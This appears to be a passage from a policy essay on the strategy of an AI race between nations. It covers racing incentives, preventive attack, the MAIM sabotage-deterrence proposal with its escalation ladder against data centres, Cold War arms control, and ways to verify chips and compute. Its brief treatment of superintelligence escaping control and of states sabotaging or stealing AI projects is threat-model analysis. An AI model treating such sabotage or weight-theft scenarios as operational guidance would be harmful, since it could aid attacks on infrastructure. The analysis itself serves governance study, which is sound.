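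An experiment gives limited support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

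The researchers had not planned to test the effects of position and opponents' choices, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. In the game, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides. Still, the players' reaction to an opponent's choice resembles the first term in Richardson's equations.

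### Whether a faster race would be safer

Two contributors to Kreps et al. disagree about the speed of the AI race. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are to building it. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster race would shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of their computing facilities. She adds that AGI, once it existed, could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

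Brundage thinks the speed of an AI race is itself the danger. Companies and armed forces in a hurry test less and protect their models poorly. Automated forces could escalate a clash before anyone understood it, and a state that feared falling permanently behind might attack first. The Cold War became more stable only after decades of diplomacy and strategic thinking, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

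The missile gap supports Kreps's view that ambiguity is dangerous, but not the remedy of a faster race. Satellites ended the missile gap, and building missiles faster would not have. A faster AI race could increase the ambiguity, because each estimate of a rival's progress would go out of date sooner. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, there is less to gain from shortening it further.

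The effect of transparency depends on what rivals can see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about each team's capability is harmful. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied what happens when two firms can each see whether the other has stopped development. Once the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, one can stop knowing that its rival will follow, and development ends at a predictable point. If they learn of it too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

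Trust also matters, because if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both keep going. With moderate trust, somewhat faster monitoring can even do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The published test scores that Kreps has in mind mostly reveal capability, so they would help less than evidence that a rival had slowed down.

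### The case against racing

Supporters of racing usually describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with the payoffs in the middle column below, where only the order of the numbers matters. They object that this view leaves out much of the danger from racing. To illustrate this, the last column subtracts 1.5 from every outcome in which at least one country races.

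| What happens | Payoff to a country, without the danger | With the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the middle column, racing is always the better choice. In the last column, a country should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. The choice depends on what each country expects of the other, so a government that announces a race may cause one it wanted to avoid. Some AI company leaders describe their position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

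The best argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of it, because in the model a leader far enough ahead takes no risks. But a country trying to build a large lead may spend years in a close race first, and its rival may steal the technology or attack before the lead is secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the winner would have to want to slow down, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

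A company that slows down alone may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three are held to the same limit on the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If each must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but all remain free to race, the chance falls only to 54 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are not forecasts.

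The United States has so far chosen AI safety rules that don't limit the pace of development. On 29 September 2026, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, committed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

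## Preventive attack on a rival nearing a decisive AI lead

A government that is losing a race can speed up, or it can attack its rival before the rival gets too far ahead. Some strategists expect AI to make an attack tempting. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, they would have a reason to stop it while they still could.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed turning the temptation to attack a rival nearing a decisive AI lead into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is based on an older argument about why shifting power leads to war.

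### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys lives and property, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. Another is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Fearon argued that preventive war results from this inability to commit rather than from the growth in power itself.

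Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it can expect to hold 0.6 of the stake in both periods, and the war costs it 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth

0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole stake in the first period. In the second period, its stronger rival will concede only what the declining state could then gain by fighting, which is its new chance of winning minus 0.1.

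| Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In the last row the declining state attacks, although war is bad for both. The rising state, if it bears the same cost, gets only 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the war. It would do better to give up the whole stake now and promise to give up a fifth of it later, which would leave it with 0.8 and the declining state with 1.2. But the declining state knows that the rising state will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

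Powell (2006), another political scientist, showed that the same mechanism explains pre-emptive attacks and fights over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. The mechanism requires a large, fast shift in power. In the example, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall from 60 per cent to below 20 per cent.

A higher cost of war or doubt about the shift can prevent war. If war costs 0.3 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth only 0.9, so even the state in the last row should wait. A nuclear war would cost vastly more. Now suppose the state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.6. If war costs 0.1, the state should attack only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the fall is coming.

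*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to the period before superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers war unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

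The example helps to explain that second finding. Suppose a state with the only AGI has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war now, and 50 per cent once its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 1.8 and peace at most 1.4, so the state should attack even though the worst it faces is equality. The state that is behind has less to gain from fighting because its chances of winning are poor.

### When the United States considered preventive attack

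From 1945 to 1954 the United States was in roughly this position, with a large nuclear lead that it expected to lose. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the bomb-making capacity of any country it did not fully trust. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a proposal for preventive nuclear strikes. Russell hoped the threat would be enough but was prepared for war if it failed.

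The Soviet atomic test of 1949 made the argument for preventive war more urgent. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The White House disowned Matthews's speech and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Truman then said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

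Eisenhower was less categorical in private. In September 1953, weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to Dulles that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". The following year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear arsenal became a serious threat. General Ridgway objected that this violated every principle on which the nation was founded. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and in December 1954 a National Security Council paper ruled out preventive war.

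Moral objections appear throughout these records and seem sincere, but they coincided with strong practical ones. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a Pentagon committee estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to do much more damage, Soviet bombers could reach some American cities. Eisenhower also asked what the victors would do with a ruined country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

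American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to get the bomb. In 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953, four years later than it actually happened. A strike planned for just before then would have come too late to prevent it.

The second case, China in 1963 and 1964, is closer to what people now propose for AI, because the target was a weapons programme rather than a whole country. Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China more than most of his advisers did. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials studied options including air strikes, sabotage by agents and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

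In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against preventive strikes on China's nuclear facilities. He expected the bomb to do little to change the balance of power, because China would have a small arsenal that it could not use without inviting its own destruction. He also warned that an attack would do serious political damage, might miss undiscovered facilities, and would at best delay China's program by a few years. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. They again sounded out the Soviet Union, which again declined, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

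The two-period example predicts this when the expected shift is small. The intelligence was also poor. In late August, analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year because they were looking for plutonium and had underestimated China's progress with enriched uranium.

Some governments have attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq started a larger programme in secret, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months after the 2025 strikes.

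### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the grounds that a rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. They predict that a great power will sabotage such a project rather than wait for either outcome, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt one. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy.

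They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, so that a government can start low and give its rival a chance to stop:

1. Spies read the developers' internal messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Saboteurs covertly steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or degrade its training and make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, and delete code.
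4. Missiles or other physical weapons hit data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres at once, or to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems without human help. Its example is a model that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running as 10,000 copies. Even if that made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. An initial lead of a few months could then become enormous.

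The threat of a preventive attack lasts only while AI projects stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to bury or fortify their largest data centres. They add that building one underground would take three to five times as long anyway, and could bring its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

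The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, which works through the threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, however, one side attacks first, when it thinks the other is getting too close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore dismiss complaints that MAIM lacks a secure second strike or that sabotage is hard to trace, because disabling a project requires neither a second strike nor traceable sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, regards the same difference as the central flaw, because Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

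### Whether rivals could see the lead coming

A government can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows the project is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is hard to know. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but it is much harder to see improvements in algorithms, model designs and the use of training data, which also drive progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with a model that apparently surprised senior officials in Washington. A breakthrough could come faster than analysts can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying can also make things worse, since the same operation can be used to monitor a rival or to steal its research.

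Overestimating a rival's AI progress and underestimating it are both dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is pulling ahead, and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. In the other, American spies fail to detect a new kind of model.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspection. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the last point is circular, because a government cannot threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and under this plan it could detect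 them only after the threat had made rivals accept inspection.

Both nuclear precedents support the critics here. American intelligence was wrong about the timing of the first Soviet and Chinese tests, even though bombs need reactors or enrichment plants that aircraft and satellites can photograph. False alarms would be as much of a problem as in nuclear warning. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is on the verge of a recursion, and that intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 30 per cent of warnings would be right. That is far below the 80 per cent certainty that the declining state needed in the earlier example. It might still be enough to justify covert sabotage, which carries little risk for the attacker, but not a missile strike.

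### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable trigger. Wildeford and Delaney ask in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* what the equivalent would be for a country that moves towards superintelligence gradually. MIRI notes that the original paper never defined its red line precisely, and that Hendrycks later gave fully automated AI research as an example in a post on X. Abecassis argues that almost no time would be left once AI research was fully automated. An earlier line would be hard to draw because general progress also brings dangerous abilities. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and its developers can extend its abilities after training.

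Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply inexact standards, such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with a vague threat and clarify it through talks, and that a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far.

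The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than its proponents suggest. When a power grid goes down, everyone agrees that it has, even if they argue about who did it. Nobody outside a laboratory would notice when AI systems went from doing 90 per cent of its research to 95 per cent. A limit on "fully autonomous" research is at least a simple rule of the kind Schelling thought rivals could recognise. But a company could comply by having one researcher approve each step without really examining it, much as an officer can approve a machine's list of targets.

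Early sabotage would also make a poor signal. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks on training partly because training runs are unpredictable and can fail for many innocent reasons. But a developer who blames a failure on a bad chip won't take it as a warning. For sabotage to work as a warning, the target has to know that it was attacked and by whom.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to see, but governments would have to give up much useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

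### What sabotage would achieve

Most sabotage would only delay the target. Developers monitor training runs closely and can restore the last good copy of a model if something goes wrong. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and more widely spread, and operators can switch it off once they notice an attack. Abecassis has often seen players representing the United States and China sabotage each other's projects in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, but both sides kept developing AI, somewhat more slowly. The gap between them hardly changes in that outcome, though everyone gains some time for safety work.

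A delay can matter if it affects only the leader. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* stresses that dominance depends on the gap between countries, not on reaching a particular threshold, and that a rival that stays nearly level is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. A country that is six months behind could therefore protect itself by delaying the leader by six months or by stealing the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. Theft carries less risk of war than a missile strike, but it spreads a dangerous technology instead of stopping it.

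Threatening only to delay a project does not deter much, however. In March 2025 Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, observed that a country loses the same thing whether it halts its own project or a rival destroys it. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and gives up 1 to attempt it. If it loses nothing beyond the project when sabotaged, it should try unless the sabotage is at least 99 per cent certain to succeed. To change that calculation, the saboteurs would have to threaten something else that the government values. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on its most extreme threats, those against targets unrelated to AI, and would lose most of what makes it less frightening than ordinary war.

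Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. The government would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. If the threats focused on recursion, it might choose a less risky method. And if it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, others would have good evidence of what it intended. The first two effects are plausible, but the third is doubtful because a government that only feared sabotage would fortify its data centres too.

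### Credibility and escalation

Governments are least likely to carry out the attacks that would do the most damage. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target country could deter the sabotage. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American hints to show that vague threats can work, but if those hints deter attacks on power grids, they may also deter attacks on the power plants that supply data centres.

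Governments would also have to see sabotage as legitimate. Today, training a large model is normal business, while firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They also note that spies and military hackers can start preparing without a new doctrine, because such preparation is already part of their job.

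That last point is persuasive for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage is cheap, deniable and familiar, so a threat to use it is believable, but it mostly just delays the rival. MAIM is thus less credible at the higher rungs, where the threatened damage is greater.

Critics mainly fear that a crisis would escalate. Mazarr and his colleagues warned in 2025 of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near paranoia. In Arnold's scenario, a government that thinks it is near superintelligence expects an attack and decides to attack first. Its rival can predict this, and so has the same reason to attack first.

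Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them by making the steps of escalation clearer. They are right that a frightened government might attack without having heard of MAIM. But the proposal adds a danger by asking countries to leave their data centres exposed. In a crisis, an exposed data centre is like the bombers that Wohlstetter worried about. The data centres that confer power are also the targets, and a country close to a decisive lead has a strong reason to rush.

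Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the stand-off to last. They hope it would hold for some years, until governments can replace it with agreements that include inspection.

### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller asks how a leading country can persuade its rivals not to attack, and sorts the answers into denial, punishment and reassurance.

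To deter attacks by denial, a country could guard its data centres and spread them out, hide the most important ones or keep spare capacity. It pays for these measures in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly when a government would lose almost nothing by attacking, because it may try even when it expects to fail.

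Deterrence by punishment costs less up front, but retaliation in kind may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might welcome the destruction of both sides' AI projects. Threats of heavier retaliation are less credible when the attack is small. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous may ignore any threat, so Mueller places a high value on the ability to trace attacks.

Reassurance makes rivals less afraid of what will happen if they don't attack. The leading country could share some of its technology, let rivals see more of its work, or deliberately leave its AI projects vulnerable, as MAIM proposes. Rivals tend to believe actions over words, and they can always doubt that the benefits will continue. The three approaches also conflict, since a country cannot fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Some measures avoid this conflict.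 Spare capacity, for example, makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone.

Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, because the risk of preventive war depends on what the other side believes. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of an AGI exercise, supports this. How seriously players considered destabilising moves depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be. Mueller admits that the advice is hard to follow, because AI companies raise money by promising enormous effects. But Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the results, in which case it would want American projects to continue so that it could spy on them.

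In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) develop the case for resilience. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire on warning. They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to ride out an attack, and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

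Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-assisted attacks by anyone. He bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country gains absolute superiority.

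Resilience follows the Cold War's lessons more closely than planned sabotage does, because it removes the reward for striking first. It also requires less knowledge of what the other side is doing. It is weakest in the case that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues. If a recursion did produce a sudden leap, a well-protected rival would still have its data centres but would be far behind. Nor does spare capacity protect against someone else losing control of their AI. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on how abrupt the change will be. Resilience is worth having whether the change is gradual or sudden, but planned sabotage makes sense only if it is sudden.

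### Whether a state with a decisive lead would hold back

Much of this fear would be misplaced if the winner of the race could be trusted to behave well. Optimists can point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack or disarm the Soviet Union.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a government with a unique weapon does not automatically try to conquer its rivals, but it does not show that a government would hold back if conquest were easy. In 1949, American officials did not believe they could defeat the Soviet Union with the bombs they had, and the Soviets in effect held Western Europe hostage. A decisive AI lead would, by definition, remove such military obstacles and leave only moral and political ones. The nuclear record cannot show how strong those are by themselves, because the United States never had to rely on them alone.

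The moral objection to an attack might also be weaker. The war that Truman and Eisenhower rejected would have killed millions of people. A country with superior AI might be able to disable a rival's laboratories or command systems while killing very few, which officials would find much easier to justify. Such an attack would resemble the sabotage that Kennedy's advisers considered against China more than the atomic bombing of 70 cities. They held back partly because they thought a small Chinese arsenal would not matter much, but a second superintelligence clearly would.

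The restraint of 1945 to 1954 was the work of two American presidents, one of whom put the case for starting a war in writing. Another government, or the same one under different leaders, might have decided otherwise. With AI, a company rather than a government may hold the lead at first, since private companies build the most capable models.

Rivals would have to decide whether to attack before they knew how the leader would use its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. American restraint after 1945 did not reassure Stalin either. Within weeks of Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he kept it going through four years in which the United States did not attack.

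## Agreements and verification

A promise of restraint reassures a rival if the rival can check it, or if breaking it would gain too little to be worth the trouble. The Baruch Plan of 1946 met neither condition. Under this American proposal, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could have used its UN veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with inspection to follow, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anyone else.

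The agreements that later succeeded required much less. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

### How the superpowers checked each other

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, without on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. The Soviet delegation was so secretive about its own forces that the negotiators worked largely from American figures.

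In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers because satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, which the agreement allowed. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, tried to address this with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The two governments also agreed on figures for each other's forces.

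Satellites could help verify limits, but an agreement also required a shared interest in having them. By 1972 each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, so neither would have gained much from a few hundred extra launchers. In 1946 the United States wanted to protect its nuclear monopoly and the Soviet Union was trying to end it, which left much less room for a bargain.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and let inspectors watch. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside and which the Soviet Union could keep. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

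New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and check whether it carried the declared number of warheads. Even a few random checks can deter cheating. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

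The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. None of these treaties ended because counting weapons became impossible, and satellites can still count silos. But the shared interest in limits has weakened, partly because China is enlarging its arsenal and never joined the treaties.

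### Why AI may be in a "dead zone" for arms control

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why governments managed to regulate nuclear technology but will probably fail with AI. Nuclear and chemical technology, like AI, have both civilian and military uses, so that alone does not explain the difference. In their view, arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when inspection does not expose other secrets.

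A technology can fail one of these tests and still be open to control. Aircraft and ships are widespread, but fighters and warships look different from airliners and ferries, so inspectors can count them without searching the whole economy. Civilian and military nuclear programmes share some equipment, but they occupy a few separate sites, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's other military assets, such as its tanks.

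Limits on military AI would be hard to verify because the same model may serve a bank and an army, and because inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the arms control "dead zone" and conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for large general-purpose models.

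They also expect AI to put other weapons in the dead zone. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like a cargo ship and hide its missile launchers. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. AI might shorten such conversions from months to hours.

Policy can sometimes make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put many missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while their space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. They made these changes to protect the missiles and lift heavier cargoes into space, but the changes also made missiles and space rockets easy to distinguish.

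Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and AI companies to do something similar on purpose by forming a cartel. Its members would make military AI recognisable without limiting AI itself. They could, for example, embed cryptographic watermarks in it, run it on special chips or separate networks, and require it to give reasons that people can follow. Auditors would check for these features. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI or receive security guarantees. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, already imposes safeguards on its customers in this way.

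Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Timber companies seek environmental certification because certified wood sells for more. Armed forces are valuable customers for AI companies, so governments could make membership a condition of military contracts.

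The proposal has a serious gap because a watermark identifies only the systems that carry it, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Inspectors would then have to search civilian systems for hidden military ones, which is the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid. Armed forces have also been mixing the two by putting commercial language models into systems such as Maven. The approach looks more promising for large weapons that others can watch, such as crewless warships, than for software.

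Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage, the first country to build AGI cannot disarm its rivals, and the rules do not reveal companies' secrets. The proposal therefore depends on no country gaining the sudden, decisive lead that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

### What inspectors could check

The dead-zone argument is strongest against proposals to inspect AI models directly. Other proposals would have inspectors check the chips that models run on, or the records of past attacks.

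Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. An international body could count the chips as they leave the factory, register their owners and look for large undeclared data centres. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment.

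Accounting for chips would not show what they were being used for, and it would become less useful as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut the number needed to a fifth each year. After two years the same model would take only 4,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary-looking building. American export controls already require licences for many advanced chips, but there is no international register of them.

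The chips themselves could provide more information. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done and also block uses that broke agreed rules.

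Rival governments would have to trust the device. They could design it together and make each other justify every choice, because a flaw that looks accidental may be a deliberate back door. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, track finished chips and test a random sample.

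Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in a thousand. If a country slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of picking at least one for testing would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent for 100 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent for a single device. The system could therefore catch a country preparing a large secret training run, but probably not one trying to extract a finished model, for which a single compromised device might be enough. It would also miss stockpiles of older chips without the security processor unless governments registered those too. Some components exist, including open-source security chips, but the complete system did not yet exist when the proposal was written.

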